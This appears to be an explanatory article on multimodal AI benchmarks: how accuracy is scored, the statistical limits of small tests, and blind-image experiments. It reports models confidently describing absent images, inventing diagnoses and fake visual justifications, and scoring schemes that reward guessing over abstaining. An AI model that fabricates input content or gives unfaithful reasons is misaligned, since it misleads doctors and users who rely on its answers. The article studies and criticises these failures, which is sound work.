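# Benchmark accuracy and trustworthiness in multimodal AI: what evaluations measure and what they miss

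## Multimodal models, their test scores and the qualities at issue

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, most often images and text, and responds with text or actions. People use them to read charts and scanned documents, to answer questions about photographs and medical scans, and to operate software through its on-screen interface. Developers and customers usually compare these models by benchmark accuracy, which is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, usually from one attempt at each. Accuracy is easy to compute and makes models easy to rank. Researchers disagree about whether a high score means that a hospital or an engineering office can depend on the model.

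### From image to answer

Most multimodal models are language models with an added component that processes pictures. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The added component converts pictures into vectors that the language model can process alongside the words.

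Alibaba's Qwen team describes a typical arrangement in its *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An encoder converts patches of the image into vectors. A connector, here a small two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one "visual token" of the length the language model requires. The language model then receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as a single sequence and writes the answer. The open model in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) has the same three parts. In the previous Qwen generation, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token.

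Some models omit one of these parts. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* presents a model with no image encoder. Little more than a single matrix multiplication prepares the image, and the language model does the visual processing itself. The image and words still end up in the same stream.

A formula in *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026), a paper on turning circuit diagrams into code, covers all these designs. For an image I, a text prompt T and an answer Y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

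P(Y | I, T) = P(y₁ | I, T) × P(y₂ | y₁, I, T) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, I, T)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the image, the prompt and the answer so far. The image appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't require any probability to change when the image does. If the wording of a question already makes one answer likely, the model can produce that answer while barely using the image. If the image is missing, the sequence is shorter, but the model still generates text.

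Training does not close this gap by itself. The language model has usually learned from a vast amount of text before it is trained on images. In Qwen3-VL, an initial stage of about 67 billion tokens adjusts only the connector, and later stages adjust the whole model. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the two usual training stages share one objective, predicting text. That objective rewards the right word whether the model derived it from the image or from patterns in language. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further and argue that language dominates the updates a model receives during joint training, while its visual features adapt too little. Developers can counteract this through their choice of data. The Qwen team added some 30 million images to train the model to read printed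 and written text, a task in which the prompt rarely gives the answer away. Models trained this way can therefore answer from text alone but need not, and researchers measure how often they do by withholding the image.

### How a question becomes a score

MMMU is a benchmark of about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. In one question, the model must label the five stages of infection, lettered A to E, in a diagram of a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria. Each of the four options lists the stages in a different order, and the first is attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation and lysis.

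An evaluator sends the model the diagram, the question, the options and an instruction about format. For its *MMMU Pro* leaderboard, Vals AI instructs the model to think step by step and to end with a line that contains only the word "Answer" and a letter. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then the final line. A short program extracts the letter from that line and compares it with the answer key. A match earns one point and anything else earns none; the reasoning is not scored. The model's accuracy is its total points divided by the number of questions, which is about 1,700. Vals AI puts the standard deviation at about one percentage point.

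The bacteriophage question also shows how a point can mislead, because a model gets the same point whether or not it has read the diagram. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave the question to Llama-3-70B, which accepts no images. Its reply included a statement that it did not see the image, and gave the first option as the standard sequence of an infection. Illustrators normally letter the stages in order, so textbook biology is enough to answer correctly.

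Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro to remove such questions. They had four text-only models attempt each MMMU question ten times without the pictures, and counted a question as answerable by a model if it answered correctly more than five times. They discarded every question that at least three of the four models could answer. They drew 1,800 questions from the remainder, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and dropped 70 questions on review, which left 1,730. They then made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photograph that includes the wording, so the model receives no separate text. The official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions.

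Medical benchmarks are often smaller and less uniform. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, which contains 315 images (104 head scans, 107 chest X-rays and 104 abdominal scans). Fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions they might ask a colleague, and rephrased and template versions brought the total to 3,515. About half the answers are "yes" or "no", in nearly equal numbers, so a system that always answered "yes" would get roughly half of those right. The test portion has 451 questions, and marking the open-ended ones requires judgement. Lau and colleagues gave a full point to any reply that properly answered the question and half a point to a partial answer, such as "right lung" where the correct answer was "right upper lobe".

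### Scores in late 2026

When Yue and colleagues introduced MMMU-Pro in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged about 52% across its two versions. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%, and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI, which uses an easier four-option format, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.64% on September 1, 2026, and has since stopped running the test on new models because the scores have saturated. Yue and colleagues put the best human experts at 88.6% on the four-option format, but they took that figure from the original MMMU and did not test people again. The leading models at least match specialists on questions of this type.

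On Chartography, which tests chart reading without tools, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 73.4% for that model, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind reports 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1, the model at the top of the Vals AI list, scored only 44.8% by Anthropic's count and 46.2% by Google's, so its successor gained almost 29 points on Anthropic's figures. Progress is fast, but a model can score near the ceiling on one visual benchmark and have a mediocre score on another.

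### The qualities at issue

Trustworthiness is the broadest term that critics of accuracy use. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, follow an international standard and define it as a system's ability to meet the expectations of those who depend on it in a way that can be checked. *Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), describes a failure to meet either part of this definition. In 200 trials, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin photograph that they had not attached. Some replies reported normal skin or gave no diagnosis, but melanoma was among the most common findings. They call a confident description of an absent image a mirage. A patient whose photograph failed to upload would expect an error message but could receive a cancer diagnosis, with nothing in the reply to show that the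 image was missing.

Reliability, a narrower quality, is how dependably a system gives correct results across repeated attempts, equivalent inputs and changed conditions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects elementary tasks on which strong models make mistakes. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. The collection includes only tasks that at least one model had already failed, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

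Consistency means giving the same answer when the same question is repeated, reworded or shown in another form, whether or not the answer is right, so a model can be consistent but unreliable. Two questions in VQA-RAD can test this: "Are there abnormal findings in the lower lung fields?" and "Are the lower lung fields normal?" A model that answers "yes" to both about the same X-ray has contradicted itself. A Microsoft Research team reports in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) that leading systems change their answers to medical questions after trivial changes to the prompt. Answers can also change with the form of the question. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model from 2024, scored 38% on the ten-option MMMU-Pro questions and 24% on the same questions shown as screenshots, so at least 14 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong.

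Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what a model based its answer on. According to Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning*, CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with descriptions, recognised a baby's pacifier 92.9% of the time when there was a baby in the picture and 30.8% of the time when there was none. The label "pacifier" alone could not reveal this difference, so researchers had to compare the two groups of pictures and trace which regions influenced the output. These were often the baby's face or the background.

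Current models write out their reasoning, but this helps a reader judge an answer only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer and is not merely plausible. Asadi and colleagues asked a model questions about images without supplying the images. In some replies, the model chose the correct answer and justified it with visual features it had invented. A correct diagnosis justified by an invented shadow on the lung earns full marks on a benchmark, but the justification would mislead a doctor who used it to decide how far to believe the diagnosis.

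Autonomy is how far a system carries out a task without a person checking or directing each step. It differs from the qualities above in that more of it is not always better, and it makes every other failure more serious. In a conversation, the user may notice that the photograph never arrived. But if a clinic lets a model sort incoming skin photographs and book appointments with nobody looking at each case, the same missing file could put a healthy person in an urgent slot and delay someone who is ill. For systems that act autonomously, Raza and colleagues would assess the whole course of action, including tool use and error recovery, along with the final output.

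Autonomous knowledge synthesis, the most demanding case, means finding, weighing and combining evidence from several sources and media into a supported conclusion without step-by-step direction. Artificial Analysis runs a Google DeepMind benchmark of roughly this kind, in which agents read architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans and produce the documents that a professional would. In a typical failure, an agent would misread one dimension on a drawing and use it in a cost estimate, so the total would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct and the references were genuine. Misreadings are not rare, given that the best model on Chartography still gets about a quarter of the questions wrong.

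### The dispute

Researchers disagree about how much of this an accuracy figure already covers. Some consider accuracy a good enough guide if the tests are hard and clean. Yue and colleagues come closest to this view, although they write about understanding, not trust. They treat shortcuts as defects of particular questions, repair those questions, and regard the result as a more rigorous test that resembles real use. Asadi and colleagues partly share this approach and propose their own cleaning procedure, B-Clean, but they warn that accuracy cannot reveal when a model has ignored the image. Others hold that evaluators must measure the other qualities separately. Raza and colleagues call benchmark scores alone an incomplete basis for judging trustworthiness, and the Microsoft Research team cautions that medical scores do not directly reflect readiness for the clinic. Kelly and colleagues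 want a separate measure of reliability, because the five best models in their trial were right 96 to 98% of the time on single attempts but averaged only 85.8% when all sixteen attempts at four variants of a task had to succeed. If the other qualities improve along with clean accuracy, measuring them separately adds expense and little information, but if they don't, a ranking by accuracy can put the less dependable model first.

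## What an accuracy figure can show in theory

A clinic that reads "90% on this test" wants to know how well the model will do on the clinic's own patients, which the test did not measure. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and AI researchers have borrowed their term "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon of interest, and separates that phenomenon from the task, the metric and the claim. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only to the extent that the task and the metric measure it.

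Measurement reliability is a property of the test, not the model. A reliable test gives the same result each time if the test-taker hasn't changed. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) compare reliability to statistical precision and validity to freedom from bias. One of their examples of poor reliability is a statistical model of teaching quality that rated Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. To illustrate poor validity, they cite software that US health programmes used to find the patients most in need of extra care. It ranked patients by expected cost, so it passed over equally ill Black patients who had had less access to treatment. Running the software again would have produced the same wrong ranking. Lengthening or repeating a test averages out random error but does not remove systematic error.

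### From "90% on this test" to "dependable in this clinic"

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score. They split the path from score to decision into separate inferences and state the conditions each one depends on. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that the thing being tested often changes between one inference and the next. The table applies their conditions to an invented case in which a model has scored 90% on 200 questions about chest X-rays and a clinic wants to use it to sort incoming scans.

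| Step | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to expected accuracy | The model would answer about 90% of further questions of this kind correctly | Nobody used the questions to build the model; they are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| From this test to other tests | It would do as well on X-rays from other hospitals | Performance holds across related data and tasks, and other metrics agree |
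| From tests to the task itself | It reads nine chest X-rays in ten correctly | The questions capture what reading an X-ray involves, the images cover the relevant conditions, and the metric reflects success |
| From the model to the clinic's system | The installed product, with its software and reviewing staff, does as well | The system, cases, conditions, outcome and period match those of the test, or someone has tested the difference |
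| From performance to a decision | The clinic should rely on it | The rule for using its answers reflects the costs of errors, is fair across groups of patients and has no harmful wider effects |

A model can answer the bacteriophage question in MMMU without reading the diagram, so a correct answer does not show that it can do the task the question is meant to test. Rankings have carried over from one test to another better than scores have. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how often any of them will be wrong elsewhere. This helps a clinic that is choosing between two products, but is little help to one that must keep its error rate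 below a fixed limit.

By contrast, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that inferring an ability such as reasoning from test scores requires a theory of how that ability should relate to other measurable things. Researchers can then check whether the scores match its predictions. The clinic doesn't need to settle that argument, because its question is about X-rays and not about reasoning in general.

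Even when every step has good evidence behind it, the chain can fail at a join. Reynolds writes B for a benchmark result, D for a defect in a system's draft and Z for the outcome after human review:

P(Z | B) = Σ over d of P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

One study may show that higher-scoring systems write fewer defective drafts, and another that reviewers catch most defective drafts. Using both results to predict how many defective drafts get past review assumes that reviewers catch the same share from high-scoring and low-scoring systems. For example, a weaker system might write 20 defective X-ray reports per hundred, of which reviewers catch 19, while a stronger system writes 5 that are more plausibly worded, of which reviewers catch 3. Reviewers catch 88% of the defective reports overall. Applying that average to each system predicts that 2.4 defective reports per hundred get past review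 from the weaker system and 0.6 from the stronger one, but the true figures are 1 and 2.

Reynolds' remedy is often to bypass the chain of assumptions between benchmark and decision. The clinic can run the complete system, staff included, on a sample of its own scans and count the errors that remain. It then uses the benchmark to choose which systems to try. The trial may well produce another accuracy figure, but the clinic needs far fewer assumptions to base its decision on it.

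### Two models that score 90%

Suppose that Model A always fails the same 10% of questions and always gets the rest right, while Model B has a 10% chance of failing any question on any attempt. Both average 90%. Repeated attempts reveal the difference, and evaluators summarise them in two ways. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p is a model's success rate on a particular question and its attempts are independent, then

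pass@k = the average over questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = the average over questions of p^k

Two models can have the same 90% accuracy but differ in how consistently they answer each question. Model A always answers nine-tenths of the questions correctly and always misses the rest, so its pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) and pass^k (the chance that all k are correct) both stay at 0.90 for any k. Model B has a 0.9 chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 0.9999 and its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. B therefore looks almost perfect on the first measure but fails about a third of the time on the second. Experimenters have found gaps of this kind in real models.

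The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures outcome consistency. A yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The measure divides the variance by that maximum and subtracts the result from 1, giving 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². Averaged over questions, this is 1 for Model A and 0.8², or 0.64, for Model B. A question that the model always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The estimate is also too high on average when there are few attempts per question. With four attempts, Model B would average about 0.73.

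Model A is easier to deploy, provided that staff can recognise the cases it fails. If it fails only on side-view X-rays, the clinic can send those to a radiologist and use the model's other answers as they are. Model B can fail on any scan, including one it read correctly yesterday, so somebody has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same preference from aviation and nuclear engineering, where designers prefer predictable failures to rarer unpredictable ones.

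If nothing about a scan shows that it belongs to A's failing tenth, the clinic may prefer model B instead. A will give the same wrong reading of such a scan all five times it is asked. B's errors are independent, so the clinic can ask it five times and take the majority answer, which will be right 99.1% of the time. Disagreement among the five answers is also a sign that the reading may be wrong. But voting works only when an attempt has no side effects. If an agent sends the wrong letter or books the wrong appointment on its first attempt, four more attempts won't undo the mistake.

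A's consistency also does not help when a case involves several different questions. Given four questions drawn at random, A and B each have about a 66% chance of answering all four correctly.

### How much 200 questions can show

Two hundred questions are a sample from all those that the evaluator might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, for an observed accuracy a on n independent questions:

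SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

A model that scores 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The margin for the difference between two such models is about six points if the evaluator treats their results as unrelated. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which narrows the margin when both tend to miss the same questions.

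Models A and B have the same standard error for different reasons. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. All of A's variance comes from the questions, so a rerun on the same questions gives an identical score even if they happened to favor A. All of B's variance comes from the answers, so averaging four attempts per question cuts its standard error to 1.1 points. A steady score on a rerun therefore shows that the measurement is repeatable, not that the questions were representative.

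The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. VQA-RAD has about eleven questions per image, and a model that misreads an image may get several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller's standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he allowed for the grouping. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of the questions about each image right, 200 questions on 40 images provide only as much information as 40 questions, and the standard error is 4.7 points.

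The formula is also unreliable for extreme scores. It gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, even though 200 right answers out of 200 don't prove that the model never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 85.1% to 93.4% for 180 right answers out of 200. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

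When a system has no failures in a test, a simple formula gives an upper bound on its true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists how many clean trials are needed to bound the failure rate at this level: 29 for below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same approximation, called the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

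The rule matters most for rare, severe errors. Suppose the clinic's model reads 200 scans without missing a collapsed lung. It could still miss one in as many as 1.5% of scans, or about 300 a year if the clinic does 20,000 scans. Even a model that made no severe errors on all 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions could have a severe error rate as high as about 0.17%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without such an error.

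Those trials must also be independent and resemble real use. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that counting the pages of one bank statement as separate trials can badly understate the uncertainty, and several scans of one patient raise the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before giving weight to a finding of zero harms. A program that only compares letters with an answer key does not check for severe errors.

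### Guessing, abstaining and stating confidence

Under the usual scoring, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is therefore never the best choice. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Suppose two models can each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the other ten questions have four options each. One model abstains on those ten and scores 90. The other guesses and scores 92.5 on average, so it ranks higher even though it adds seven or eight confident errors. Similarly, a model that reports a missing image scores zero on that question, while one that invents the image's contents may pick the right letter.

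A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs m points, answering earns p − m(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p is greater than m/(1 + m). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set m/(1 + m) = t and solve for m:

m = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) At t = 0.75, the model that abstained keeps its 90 points, and the one that guessed falls to an expected 92.5 − 3 × 7.5 = 70 points.

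Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in each question's instructions. They concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies by use, but argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model receives it in advance. Training experiments suggest that such incentives work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. Better scoring would not remove every error, because Kalai and colleagues show that some arise from the statistics of a model's initial training on text.

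A model can also give an answer and attach a confidence to it. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the model is right. To measure it, evaluators sort N answers into bins by stated confidence. If bin b holds n_b answers with average confidence c_b and accuracy y_b, then

calibration error = Σ over b of (n_b/N) × |y_b − c_b|

The Brier score works on single answers. With c_i as the confidence in answer i, and y_i equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

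Brier score = (1/N) × Σ over i of (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract them from 1 so that higher is better. Three cases show how these scores can change while Model A's accuracy stays at 90%. If it assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.09, but the confidence doesn't help the clinic decide which answers to check. If it assigns 100% to its correct answers and 0% to its wrong ones, both scores are zero and the clinic knows exactly which scans to refer. If it assigns 100% to every answer, both scores are 0.10.

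### How far high accuracy reaches

Much of what critics want to measure separately follows from accuracy once accuracy is high enough. Let a be a model's true accuracy on some population of inputs. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − a, and the chance that at least one of k attempts fails cannot be larger than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

pass^k ≥ 1 − k(1 − a)

The argument holds however the model works and whether or not the attempts are independent. At 99% accuracy, four attempts at a question all succeed at least 96% of the time, and at 99.9%, ten attempts all succeed at least 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, pass^k lies between a^k and a. Model B has the minimum value and Model A the maximum, so B is as inconsistent as a model with 90% accuracy can be. Outcome consistency also has a minimum, (2a − 1)², which is about 0.96 at 99% accuracy.

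Real models can do much better than the bound. At 97% accuracy, about the level of the best models in the trial by Kelly and colleagues, the bound guarantees a success rate of only 52% for sixteen attempts in a row, but those models averaged 85.8%. High accuracy also limits how often severe errors can occur, because a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases cannot be dangerously wrong more often than that. This is a serious argument for concentrating on accuracy, because a developer who gets it close enough to 100% also gets consistency, even if no one measures it.

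A small test cannot show that a model's true accuracy is high enough to guarantee reliable results over many attempts. A perfect score on 200 independent questions shows, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is above 98.5%. At that accuracy, the chance that every attempt is correct is at least about 94% for four attempts, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 76% for sixteen. At 90% accuracy, the guaranteed minimum for ten attempts is zero.

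A model's accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a number of future tasks without failure under an operational profile, meaning the mix of requests users actually make. Suppose that the tenth of questions that Model A, the more consistent model, fails are the X-rays from portable bedside machines. In a hospital where 40% of X-rays come from such machines, A's accuracy falls to 60%, while B's stays at 90%.

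The bound can absorb a limited shift of this kind. If no type of case is more than w times as common in the clinic as in the test, the error rate in the clinic is at most w(1 − a), and

pass^k ≥ 1 − kw(1 − a)

With 99% accuracy and w = 4, four attempts still all succeed at least 84% of the time, provided the model's error rate on each type of case stays the same. That assumption may not hold. Scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet even though the researchers had tried to copy the original conditions. For a type of case that the test left out, such as scans from a new machine, w has no upper limit and the bound guarantees nothing.

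Differences in severity are harder to correct for, because accuracy counts every error equally. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a catastrophe that happens in 1% of runs.

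Suppose that Model C misreads 1% of scans and each error leads to one repeat reading, which counts as one unit of harm. Model D misreads only 0.5%, but one in ten of its errors is a missed collapsed lung, which counts as 1,000 units. D makes half as many errors but does about fifty times as much harm per scan. Its dangerous errors occur once in 2,000 scans, so a test of 200 scans would include none about nine times out of ten.

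## Experiments that remove or swap the image

A score on X-ray questions is evidence about X-ray reading only if the model used the X-rays. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the images, which gives the model's blind baseline. Researchers have long measured it. According to Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, the early benchmark VQA was published in 2015 with results for a model that received only the questions. On Visual7W, also an early benchmark, models that received only the question and the options were competitive with models that also saw the image. In response, VQA v2 (2017) paired questions with complementary images that lead to different answers.

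Large language models revived the problem because they have far more background knowledge than earlier models. MMStar, a 2024 benchmark, excludes every candidate question that language models answered correctly without the image, and people chose the final set by hand. Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro in a similar way. Both teams were looking for faulty questions. Later experiments also examined how models respond when the image is missing.

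### Questions about images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. Every question refers to an image that is not provided. GPT-5 classified each reply by whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average.

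The models invented specific details about images they had not been given. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 said it was kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was heart muscle. GPT-5 also reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality, which could mislead a doctor as badly as a false diagnosis.

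The rate depends heavily on the prompt. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to 90–100% for most models. In the companies' own apps, models detected the missing image more often, but a line stating that the message had one attachment largely removed this advantage. The prompt in the skin-photograph trials contained such a line, so it gave Gemini 3 Pro false information about its input. Software can produce the same contradiction if it records an attachment that never arrives.

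An automated judge can also overcount. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) had people label 420 replies to questions with blank or wrong images. A judge with the same instructions as Asadi's, running on a smaller model, caught 96% of the mirages, but only about half of the replies it flagged were mirages. One reason is that the judge is not given the image, so it counts a confident, accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage. This error cannot occur in Phantom-0, where there is no image content to describe.

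### How much of a score survives

Asadi and colleagues next measured how much of an ordinary benchmark score depends on images. They ran four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, VQA-RAD, two video tests, a microscopy test called MicroVQA and a medical exam called MedXpertQA-MM. They then repeated the runs with the same prompts but no images. Their "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Mirage scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

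This ratio overstates how much the text gives away, because some blind answers are lucky. Suppose that a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them on four-option questions. The raw ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance c of success, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c)/(1 − c)

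By this measure, the model knows 73% of the answers with images and 47% without them. The corrected ratio is

(a_blind − c)/(a_full − c) = (60 − 25)/(80 − 25) ≈ 0.64

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, the only kind Asadi and colleagues used from VQA-RAD. A model that scores 80% with the scans and guesses at random without them has a raw ratio of 0.63 and a corrected ratio of zero. The correction assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know, but a model that declines to answer can score below chance.

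Asadi and colleagues give exact counts for three of the models on three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, against 76.0% with them. The raw ratio of these scores is 0.63, and correcting for guessing among the four options in their version of the test lowers it to 0.45. The score without images is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, although Yue and colleagues had already filtered the benchmark to remove questions answerable from text.

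The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM also exceeded its score without images. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so it also gained the most from the images.

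A high blind baseline is therefore evidence that the test is weak, not that the model ignores images. A model that can answer a question from its wording may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. The AI critic Gary Marcus went further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, concluding that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive. The experiment does not support that forecast, since GPT-5.1 scored 28 points lower on MMMU-Pro without the images.

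A model can score well on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without access to the images. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model released about nine months before the benchmark, and trained it on 100,000 of the public questions and answers without the images. On the private test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its success must come from regularities in the questions and options, though it also had the advantage of training on questions in the same style, which the radiologists did not. The result discredits rankings on ReXVQA, but it does not show that larger models exploit the same regularities.

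Asadi and colleagues also ran a second blind test, in which they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower than when they removed the image without telling the model, on all three benchmarks they tried. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in 23 when the model was not told, higher in five when it was, and equal in two. They infer that the model has two modes and that it can exploit hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it is not told the image is missing. If so, designers who look for weak questions by asking models to guess will miss some. But this evidence comes from one model, and the added text may have made it more hesitant.

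### Changing the image and the options

*The Illusion of Readiness* describes five stress tests that vary the input in more ways. The Microsoft team took questions from medical quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Most questions combine a short case description with one or more images. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after each change for the five stronger models. A sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly even with full input.

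| Test and change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, NEJM | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| 1. Image removed, JAMA | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| 2. Image removed, image-necessary questions | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
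| 3. Options reordered, no image | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 33.7 → 33.7 | 3.4 → 0.6 |
| 3. Options reordered, with image | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 | 61.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 46.3 → 46.9 |
| 4. All wrong options replaced, no image | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 33.7 → 17.1 | 3.4 → 2.3 |
| 4. All wrong options replaced, with image | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 | 61.7 → 89.1 | 58.9 → 85.1 | 46.3 → 84.0 |
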